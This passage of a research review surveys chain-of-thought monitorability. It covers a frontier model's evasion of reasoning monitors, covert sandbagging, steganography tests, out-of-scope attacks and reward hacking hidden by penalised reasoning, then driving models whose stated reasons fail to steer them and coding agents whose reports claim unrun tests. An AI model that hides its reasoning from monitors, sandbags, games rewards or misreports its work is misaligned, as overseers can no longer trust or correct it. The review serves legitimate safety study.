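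In one example, the models were told to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. Sol's chain of thought named the official anyway. Astra's described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, but Astra still answered correctly. The question tests memory, so Astra had little need to write out its reasoning. In another example, Astra wrote out a physics calculation in alternating capital and small letters. The calculation stayed readable, so a monitor would have lost no information.

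OpenAI found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and that it rose along with the ability to work without a chain of thought. OpenAI is still investigating why.

### Tests that told the model to hide

In a further set of tests, Astra was given a forbidden task and, in most cases, told to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests of this kind. Such tests measure what the model can do when instructed, not how often it would try to evade detection on its own.

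In one test, the model had to carry out a sabotage task alongside ordinary coding in a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems. Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI's production monitoring system sometimes did not rate the sabotage as a high enough priority to alert the security team.

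*Sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was harder to catch. When researchers told the models to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. Seeing the actions did not help much, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

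The researchers told Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor reading its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the prompt mentioned the monitor, without telling Astra to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. In the sandbagging test, however, mentioning the monitor made no clear difference.

The researchers also looked for *steganography*, a hidden code in which harmless-looking text carries the real reasoning. They gave Astra difficult maths problems to solve secretly during a programming job. The problems normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI infers that the risk is probably limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. The test is good evidence about long calculations, but the limit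 is less reassuring than it would have been for Sol, because Astra can do much more without writing.

The drop in ordinary monitorability appeared in tests where nobody told the model to hide anything, so the artificiality of the evasion tests is no reason to discount it.

### Better behaviour, with a complication

The same system card reports that Astra behaves better than Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
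|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first three rows are for the highest reasoning effort, and OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke bad behaviour. The last row covers 54,218 tasks, on which Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73.

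The first three tests mainly measure what the models did. For the last, OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, which had become less informative. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore come from a change in what Astra writes rather than in what it does. The other tests also showed large differences, so this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning also showed suspicion that it was in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's advantage remained when those cases were left out, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found remarks about being in a test in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on the reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

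AISI's results were less favourable. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In a group of runs likely to provoke such attacks, Astra considered the scope in its chain of thought every time, and often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway. It also often said the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions. This is a fairly good case for a monitor, because the warning signs appeared in the chain of thought.

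### Whether looping is the cause

Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn repeats this as fact, and says OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote publicly only that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks recurrent depth is highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model that has more layers and no recurrence. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses the technique.

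There is a reasonable case that looping is not the cause. Pachocki says monitoring is getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and the system card makes the same claim about controllability in particular, using the words "quite confident". Controllability also rose during training, when a model's architecture normally stays the same, which supports this view. Raschka adds that more capable models have always written less, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but few people would call Sol opaque because it writes less.

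However, extra depth does allow more unwritten computation, and a factor of two may matter a lot. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon without a chain of thought. At that rate, twice as many layers would lengthen it about sixfold, which is nearly the difference between Sol and Astra. But the estimate is uncertain, Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4 rather than Sol, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Depth could therefore explain much of that difference or very little of it.

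The post also quotes Greenblatt's worry that the number of loops, though low now, might be easy to increase. Whether developers increase it depends on whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable, though a larger model might differ. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Kahn quotes, worries that other companies will go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

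### Experiments on small looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested looping more directly, by changing the number of loops in the same model, Ouro, which uses four by default. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the chain of thought stated that the model had relied on it.

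As in the hint experiments, some answers would have been right anyway. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the accuracy with the guess and *p*<sub>0</sub> the accuracy without it, the guess must account for at least this share of the correct answers:

*R* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

The monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags, divided by *R* and capped at 1. If the guess raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, *R* is 0.5, and a monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers scores 0.6.

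The score dropped most clearly when the prompt told the model to conceal the influence of the guess. Going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller Ouro model's score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. On the other five tasks, the score stayed fairly stable. Neither shorter chains nor lower accuracy explained the drops. In one logic puzzle, the chain of thought referred to the guess 22 times with four loops, 6 times with six and not at all with eight.

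A comparison across models gave a different result. Under the same instruction to conceal, Nanbeige averaged 78.75%, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66% and 79%. These models differ in training as well as design, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the one within Ouro. Wang and colleagues conclude that more loops can reduce monitorability on some tasks, but that looping alone doesn't make a model less monitorable. All of their looped models were much smaller than Astra.

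Other developers have also reported difficulties with monitoring. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, is "more challenging compared to past models", though its chain of thought is still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. They say Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos-class models. If all three companies have this problem, rising capability or shared training methods may explain it better than one company's architecture, but none of them has published enough to settle the question.

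### Training that cleans up the text

A developer who sees a model planning to cheat in its chain of thought may be tempted to train the model to stop producing such thoughts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied the effects of this training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They worked with OpenAI reasoning models on coding tasks, where models sometimes cheat by subverting the tests that grade them. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, could catch this cheating by reading the chain of thought, which could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs.

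Penalising the bad thoughts made the models hide their intent and did not stop most of the misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

For example, suppose cheating earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.3 on average because the task is hard, and mentioning cheating in the chain of thought loses 1 point. Cheating openly then earns 0, honest work 0.3, and cheating without mentioning it 1. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns most, so if the model can cheat without mentioning it, the penalty trains it to do so. The monitor then reports fewer problems, and the developer may think the training worked. A model with Astra's control over its text would presumably learn to cheat this way more easily.

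This is the reverse of Hase and Potts's training, which rewarded models for disclosing a hint's influence. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this kind acted on Astra's chain of thought. But Korbak lists indirect effects of training as a threat separate from direct pressure, drift away from legible English, and a move to unwritten reasoning. Rewarding brevity could have had such an indirect effect, since most of Astra's gap came from short chains.

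### Five things to disclose

Most of the evidence on Astra comes from its own developer. Davies and Oliver Guest circulated a proposal in July 2026 for what companies should publish about monitorability, and Davies and Bearman updated it after Astra's release. From 21 candidates, they chose five indicators:

- **Access and architecture:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the model's basic design
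- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the text
- **Faithfulness:** how well the text matches the computation, across a range of tests
- **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone

Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported all five indicators, but none of the three has reported every one. The first indicator would help settle the argument about looping, because outsiders could check the number of loops and test whether the model needs its chain of thought. The last indicator would show a change that a single score can miss. In Astra's case, monitoring by actions improved while monitoring by chain of thought got worse, and both changes reduced the advantage of reading the chain of thought.

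Davies and Bearman hope that publishing these figures would embarrass companies that let monitorability decline. They admit that OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew heavy scrutiny and released Astra anyway. They also let each company choose its own tests, which allows better methods later but makes scores hard to compare, so they want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent body, to repeat their audit with more access.

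Published scores would also mislead if a model could make itself look easier to monitor during tests. OpenAI checked for this by asking Astra to make itself easier or harder to monitor on a coding test. Astra could lower its score on request but not raise it.

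## Driving models that write a reason before they steer

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, for driving takes in camera images, writes a reason such as "Slow down for the cyclist ahead", and then outputs a trajectory, which is a path along the road. Unlike a chatbot's chain of thought and answer, which are both text, the reason and the trajectory are different kinds of output, and in some systems a separate network produces the trajectory. Researchers can change the sentence and measure in metres how far the trajectory moves, which makes it easier to test in this respect than a multiple-choice answer.

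### From camera images to a trajectory

Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip company Nvidia, is a popular subject for such tests. According to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the model takes in images from several cameras at several moments, along with a record of the car's recent motion. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason reads all this as one sequence of tokens and continues it with a reason. The standing instruction is to output the reasoning first and then the trajectory, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).

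A second network, the *action expert*, produces the trajectory by starting from random noise and refining it. In training, engineers take the path *a* that a human driver followed and mix it with noise ε:

*z*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *t*)ε + *ta*

They train the network to output the direction from the noise to the path, *a* − ε. To plan a drive, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that the network gives:

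*x*<sub>k+1</sub> = *x*<sub>k</sub> + Δ*t* · *v*(*x*<sub>k</sub>, *t*<sub>k</sub>; *c*)

After the last step, *x* gives 64 accelerations and curvatures, which determine the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The written reason can affect the steering only through *c*, the information that the action expert reads from the vision-language model. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the action expert attends to everything stored in the matching layer of the vision-language model, including the reason, the images, the motion record and the prompt. The expert can therefore use the reason, but the design doesn't force it to.

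*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, describes two other arrangements. AutoVLA writes its reason and then continues the same sequence with tokens that represent movements. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its trajectory generator receives a single planning token instead of the written answers.

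### The developers' case for written reasons

Systems that turn images directly into motion drive well in ordinary traffic, but they are fragile in rare and dangerous situations, for which they have few examples to learn from. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that written reasoning should help because the model can consider alternatives before choosing one. People and safety monitors can also check the reasons, and trainers can reward good ones.

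Nvidia's team thought earlier collections of driving explanations were poorly suited to this. Some explanations contained irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, or vague advice to be cautious. Others referred to events later in the video, which the driver could not have known about. The team's *Chain of Causation* data link each reason to a specific driving decision and to evidence the driver could already see.

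With this training, plans for challenging cases were up to 12% more accurate than those of a model that output only trajectories. In simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are the developer's figures, and they do not show that the car uses the written reason as it drives. Learning to predict good reasons could improve how the network represents a scene, even if the written reason does not affect the action expert's output.

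The team then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasons, good trajectories and agreement between the two, and agreement rose by 37%. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward for agreement was necessary because, in Nvidia's own tests, rewarding the quality of the reasons alone had made the trajectories worse. But a model can earn this reward either by changing its path to fit the reason or by changing the reason to fit a path it would have taken anyway, in which case the reason has no control over the steering.

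### Comparing the reason with the path

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the paths chosen by ten models matched the reasons they wrote first. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second recordings of situations such as road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and fast overtaking. These situations test the models better than ordinary driving would, because almost any reason would match almost any sensible path on an empty straight road.

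The measure covers four stated actions: the steering and the acceleration for the first three seconds of the plan, and the same for the last two. For each one, a small language model converts the text into a list of numbers, *z*. A program compares *z* with a reference list μ<sub>c</sub> for every standard action *c* and picks the most similar:

*ŷ* = argmax<sub>c</sub> cos(*z*, μ<sub>c</sub>)

Simple rules then classify what the planned path does in the same period. The coherence score is the share of actions that match, and a plan is *fully coherent* if all four match. The text classifier correctly classified about 95% of reworded actions in English, Spanish and Chinese, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatches.

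Wagner and colleagues also scored the plans on a scale from 0 (a crash) to 10 (driving like an expert), with 4 for a safe plan that ignores the driving instruction. They then used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the stated actions directly, and scored the result. Seven of the ten models are shown here.

| Model | Fully coherent | Average coherence | Score of the model's own path | Score of the stated actions |
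|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 0.67 | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| OneVL | 39% | 0.77 | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 0.73 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 0.59 | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 0.61 | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 0.56 | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 0.50 | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Alpamayo 2 planned better than any other model but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenarios. Full coherence is a strict standard because all four actions must match the text. If each matched independently with probability 0.56, all four would match in about 10% of plans. Still, an average of 0.56 means the path contradicted the text on almost half the actions. Cosmos-Reason2's leading score of 50% may overstate its coherence. The model often just copied the car's past trajectory, and the researchers then substituted a straight path at constant speed, which matches any reason for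 carrying on as before.

Executing the stated actions improved the score for eight of the ten models. When the stated actions and the model's own trajectory scored differently, the stated actions scored higher 86% of the time for AutoVLA and 80% for OneVL. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models reason well but are bad at turning their reasoning into a trajectory. The exceptions are the two Alpamayo models, whose stated actions scored higher only 46% and 38% of the time, so departing from them usually improved the score.

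The comparison somewhat favours the stated actions, because the researchers tuned the car-motion model on expert drives from the same dataset, while the driving models were not trained on that dataset. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the gain of 0.05 is smaller than the variation between runs. Molmo2-ER gained the most, and its own paths were the worst, so the finding partly reflects how poor some of the models' paths were.

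### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the path depends on the text by editing the reason each model wrote and having it plan again from the same images. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, rewrote the decision so that "left" became "right", negated it with a fixed template, or swapped in a decision from another scene. They then measured how far the path moved, averaged over its whole length.

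A network may react to new wording even when the meaning is the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = *D*(path after the edit, original path) − *D*(path after a paraphrase, original path)

Here *D* is the average distance between the two paths. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres.

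The effect of blanking the cameras gives a scale for judging whether such a distance is large. For Alpamayo-1.5, blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres. The most effective edit moved it 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is about 19% of the shift from blanking. The table gives all the effects as percentages of that shift. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are two sets of recorded drives.

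| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Rewrite decision | Negate decision | Swap decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 19 | 18 | 14 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than a paraphrase. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the reason had about the same effect as paraphrasing it, while every change to the decision moved the path noticeably.

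The KAIST group also erased an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view and had the model write a new reason. None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still there, which is evidence that the text responds to the scene. However, the paths did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a truck on the left. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed roughly the same.

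### Coherence and influence come apart

In a further test, Manalu and colleagues left the reasons unchanged and checked whether a model that had written it would go left or right produced a path ending on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM (93%) and in 66 of 74 on the recordings used for Alpamayo. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 (46%), which is close to chance. AutoVLA's typical "left" and "right" paths ended 7.06 metres apart, compared with one centimetre for Alpamayo-1.5.

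AutoVLA is much more coherent than the other model, but the meaning of its sentence has less influence on its path. Its text can state the right direction without determining it. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, both the sentence and the path can follow it, and the car will still turn left after someone edits the sentence. Changing the instruction while keeping the sentence fixed would test this explanation.

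A written reason can also affect the steering even when the path contradicts it. Suppose a bend in the road would take Alpamayo two metres to the left, and writing a reason to nudge right reduces that by half a metre. The path still ends on the left, so it counts as a contradiction. A car that swerves round an obstacle and returns to its lane could be misclassified too. Such cases probably account for some of the 84 contradictions. But if the written reasons strongly affected direction, the "left" and "right" paths should still end more than a centimetre apart on average.

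ORION resembles AutoVLA. In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ORION in a driving simulator. Its stated acceleration or braking was consistent with its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a reason that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned distance in 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order had almost exactly the same effect, and the word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect. The text clearly affects ORION's driving, but apparently not through what it means.

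Nguyen and colleagues also found that some of Alpamayo's mismatches were due to timing. The car began to slow early, and its text still called for braking when the car was barely moving. A score that compares text and motion moment by moment counts this as incoherence, although the car did slow down.

### Why studies of the same model disagree

Chembu and colleagues found that the written reason had no influence on the path Alpamayo-1.5 planned, and they call the reasoning ornamental. They used one recorded scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced the model's reason with each of five others: slow down for a pedestrian, brake for a red light, accelerate, turn left, or turn right. The five paths coincided, even when the researchers hid the images, the car's motion record or both.

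Nguyen's group found that the written reason strongly influenced the same model's driving. On an empty simulated road, a reason that mentioned a non-existent car shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. When the researchers inserted this reason at every step of a simulated drive, the car had actually travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds. On another route, the model failed all four attempts because it hallucinated speed bumps and animals and kept getting stuck. When the researchers inserted a reason to accelerate, it finished every time.

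| Study | Scenes | Change to the reason | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chembu and colleagues | one recorded scene | five contradictory reasons | none visible |
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded events | a different decision | path moves 0.48 to 0.64 m more than after a paraphrase |
| Nguyen and colleagues | empty simulated roads | an imaginary pedestrian or car | 15 to 20 m less travelled after 5.9 s |
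| Wagner and colleagues | 400 rare scenarios | text hidden from the action expert | planning score rises from 4.69 to 4.81 |

Much of the disagreement could come from the choice of scenes. The KAIST average may combine many scenes where the text has no effect, probably including a clear road with a green light, with a few where it matters a lot. Nguyen's group found that the text has less influence when the cameras give a strong signal. On an empty road there is little to contradict an imaginary car, and Alpamayo had not been trained on images from that simulator, so it may have relied on the text more than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

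The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Chembu and colleagues compared curves on a plot, where a shift of half a metre is easy to miss because a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. Wagner's group measured the quality of the plans, not how far they moved, so individual paths could have changed without affecting the average score. Nguyen's largest figures come from a small push repeated at every step.

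None of this explains why the reason had no effect even with the images and the motion record hidden, when the model should have relied mainly on the text. The result would be the same if the new text never reached the action expert. The other two groups that replaced the text checked for such faults by feeding the model's own reason back in, and in Nguyen's tests this changed nothing, as it should. Chembu's method detected an influence in another model, OpenREAD, once the images were hidden, but OpenREAD has a different design. For ordinary roads, the KAIST estimate is probably the best available, because it covers hundreds of recordings in the format Alpamayo was built for.

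A model can drive well even if changing its written reason has little effect on its driving. For example, it should ignore the text when the text is wrong and the cameras show a clear road. But a model that routinely ignores the text is basing its driving on something other than its stated reason.

### Hazards that the model detects but does not brake for

Sometimes the model gives a correct reason but the car doesn't follow it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), Cercola, Luo and colleagues from Milan, Stanford and Nvidia placed a stationary obstacle in Alpamayo-1.5's lane in a simulator. They paired each scene with an identical one without the obstacle. In 58.1% of the model's plans, the car drove into the space the obstacle occupied.

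The model had detected the obstacle. A probe could distinguish the two versions of a scene almost perfectly from the network's visual activity, and the written reason often mentioned the hazard. At a distance of 8 metres, most plans included braking, but too late.

Letting the car replan as it approached a stationary vehicle did not help. In 24 reconstructed street scenes, adding such a vehicle raised frontal collisions from about a quarter of drives to four-fifths, even though gentle braking would have been enough to stop in time.

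To find out what the plans did depend on, Cercola and colleagues changed one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned travel distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping in the reason from another clip had the least effect. The model seems mostly to keep the car at its current speed. That is usually a good guess in recorded traffic, because people rarely drive fast towards a stationary object in their lane.

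In another test, the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the distance the model planned to drive increased by 0.41 metres.

These results also affect how to read the KAIST percentages, which are measured against the effect of blanking the cameras. If that effect is small for speed, then 19% of it is a smaller influence on braking than it sounds. Alpamayo relies more on its cameras for steering, so the same percentage there would mean a larger influence.

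All the hazards were artificial, so the figures do not estimate how often a real car would crash. In 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object ahead, mostly a vehicle parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of plans entered the object's space, and none of those moments required braking.

### Attempts to tie the action to the reason

Nvidia's reward for agreement may have given the text more influence. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was trained without reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it. In Nguyen's single-step tests, inserted reasons had only a fifth to a third as much effect on the older model as on the newer one. However, Nguyen and colleagues say the newer one also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The reward did not make the stated direction reliable,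 since the older model drove in the direction it stated in 59 of 121 scenes, almost the same rate as the newer one.

The reward may have made Alpamayo worse at causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues asked models causal questions about driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Cosmos-Reason2, a general model from the family Alpamayo is built on, answered 70.6% correctly, and Alpamayo-1.5 only 36.9%. The researchers suspect that rewarding agreement penalises any reasoning that does not fit typical driving, but they compared three differently trained models and did not retrain any of them to test this. Alpamayo scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing, and unreadable answers counted as wrong, so its low score may partly reflect a lost ability to answer in the required form.

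Wagner's group made the text part of the control system by executing the stated actions, which raised average coherence to at least 0.88 for every model. Engineers can then concentrate on whether the stated actions are good, as with a decision tree that replaces a neural controller. But a phrase like "steer slightly left" doesn't specify how far. Even actions extracted from an expert's drive scored only 5.93 out of 10 when executed. The reason given for an action could also still be false.

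Cercola and colleagues instead intervened while the action expert was refining its trajectory. They added a term to each step:

*x*<sub>k+1</sub> = *x*<sub>k</sub> + Δ*t* · *v*(*x*<sub>k</sub>, *t*<sub>k</sub>; *c*) − η<sub>k</sub>∇*E*(*x*<sub>k</sub>; *s*)

*E* is a penalty that grows as the plan runs past a safe stopping point, *s* describes the obstacle, and η<sub>k</sub> sets how strongly the penalty pushes the plan back. The network's weights stay the same. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where there was no longer room to stop for a car or truck. In 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake to avoid a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. The action expert was evidently able to brake in time.

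A working car would have to find the obstacle itself. A small network that read the obstacle's position from Alpamayo's own visual activity cut the failure rate from 65.0% to 11.7% on simulated sites new to the network. The network did not transfer to a second simulator, and even after retraining there, it had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from one driving ahead.

The researchers also tried using the written reason to decide when to apply the penalty. Adding it to a simple visual detector raised the share of hazards caught from 71% to 87%, but also increased false alarms. Adding it to a better detector raised the share caught by less than one percentage point and false alarms by 16.7 points. The best-performing version therefore brakes for what the network detects, whether or not the written reason mentions it.

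## Coding agents that state a plan, act and report

A *coding agent* is a language model that carries out a programming task by reading files, editing them and running commands, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. It may take dozens of steps after stating its plan, so it has much more time to depart from that plan than a driving model, which writes its reason just before it steers and plans only a few seconds ahead. The developer is often doing something else while the agent works, and comes back to a message about what it did.

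A session like this can leave three records:

- The *plan* is what the agent says it will do, in ordinary prose or in a task list.
- The *log* is the software's own list of the agent's tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command.
- The *report* is the agent's final message, which describes the work and its results.

The language model writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software keeps the log, so researchers can check both texts against it. The log has gaps, however. If the agent runs a script that edits twenty files, the log may contain only the command that started the script.

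Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the three records in 5,851 sessions where developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

### How far the work departs from the plan

Prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, so the researchers turned all three records into sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then measured how far the log departed from the plan:

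divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

*P* is the plan, *L* is the log and |*P*| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS is the length of the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both the plan and the log, even if other steps come between them.

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run, and its log lists read, read, write, write. The longest sequence common to both is read, write. This covers two of the three planned steps, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. The agent never ran the program. The extra read and write don't count against it, because the measure covers only whether the agent did what it planned.

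In the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log, the median divergence was also about 1/3. On average, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps.

The measure probably misses some departures, because an agent that plans to edit the login page and edits the payment page instead has still done a "write". The results also depend on what counts as the plan. Some sessions had both a task list and plans in prose, and the two agreed poorly. Agents tended to write the task list early and in the user's terms, while the prose covered the next few steps in the code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled the two and acknowledge that using only one would have given different figures.

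### What the report mentions

The average report covered about 9% of the agent's actions, mostly because reports are much shorter than sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as covering only one, and four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, which is too long for people to read.

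The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. The lists were no less accurate when the agent had departed from its plan, so a report with little detail is not a sign that the agent did so.

A more worrying possibility is that an agent reports what it planned instead of what it did. To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated a *repair index*, where *R* is the sequence of actions in the report:

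repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

The index is positive if the report resembles the plan more than the log. Here are three reports the agent could write in the example above:

| Report | Share found in the plan | Share found in the log | Repair index |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, write, run | 3/3 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| read, write | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0 |
| read, write, write | 2/3 | 3/3 | −1/3 |

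An agent that reports read, write, run has described its plan, including a step it never took.

The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But the index rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports were closer to the log when agents kept to the plan, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it. The researchers connect this with Suchman's argument that plans get much of their apparent authority from accounts people give afterwards.

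The index's formula produces part of this correlation. At zero divergence, the whole plan appears in the log in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the index can't be positive. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records hardly changed the result, but it doesn't remove this constraint. Researchers could measure the formula's contribution by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session. Until somebody does, the lean towards the plan is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

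### A claim checker that failed

The developer mainly wants to know whether the agent's report is true, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or a command, and a language model to judge most of the rest. With both methods combined, they found no support in the log for 35.3% of claims.

The researchers then judged 99 of the same claims by hand, without first seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model only 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the researchers only 36%, so the model was much too lenient.

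This failure rules out any conclusion about how often agents make false claims. The researchers report the 35.3% but conclude only that it is probably too low. The 36% from the hand coding can't replace it, because the researchers chose those claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims.

Their other results mostly hold. A lenient checker makes reports look more complete, so the true share of actions mentioned is probably below 9%. Divergence and the repair index depend instead on a language model's extraction of planned steps from prose. The extraction was more accurate, although 33 of the 171 steps extracted in a test were not in the text.

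In one claim that failed the hand check, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command.

### Changing the plan an agent receives

These sessions can't show whether the plans influenced the work, because nobody changed a plan to see what would happen. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed plans that people had written and analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. SWE-agent's standard instructions are to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

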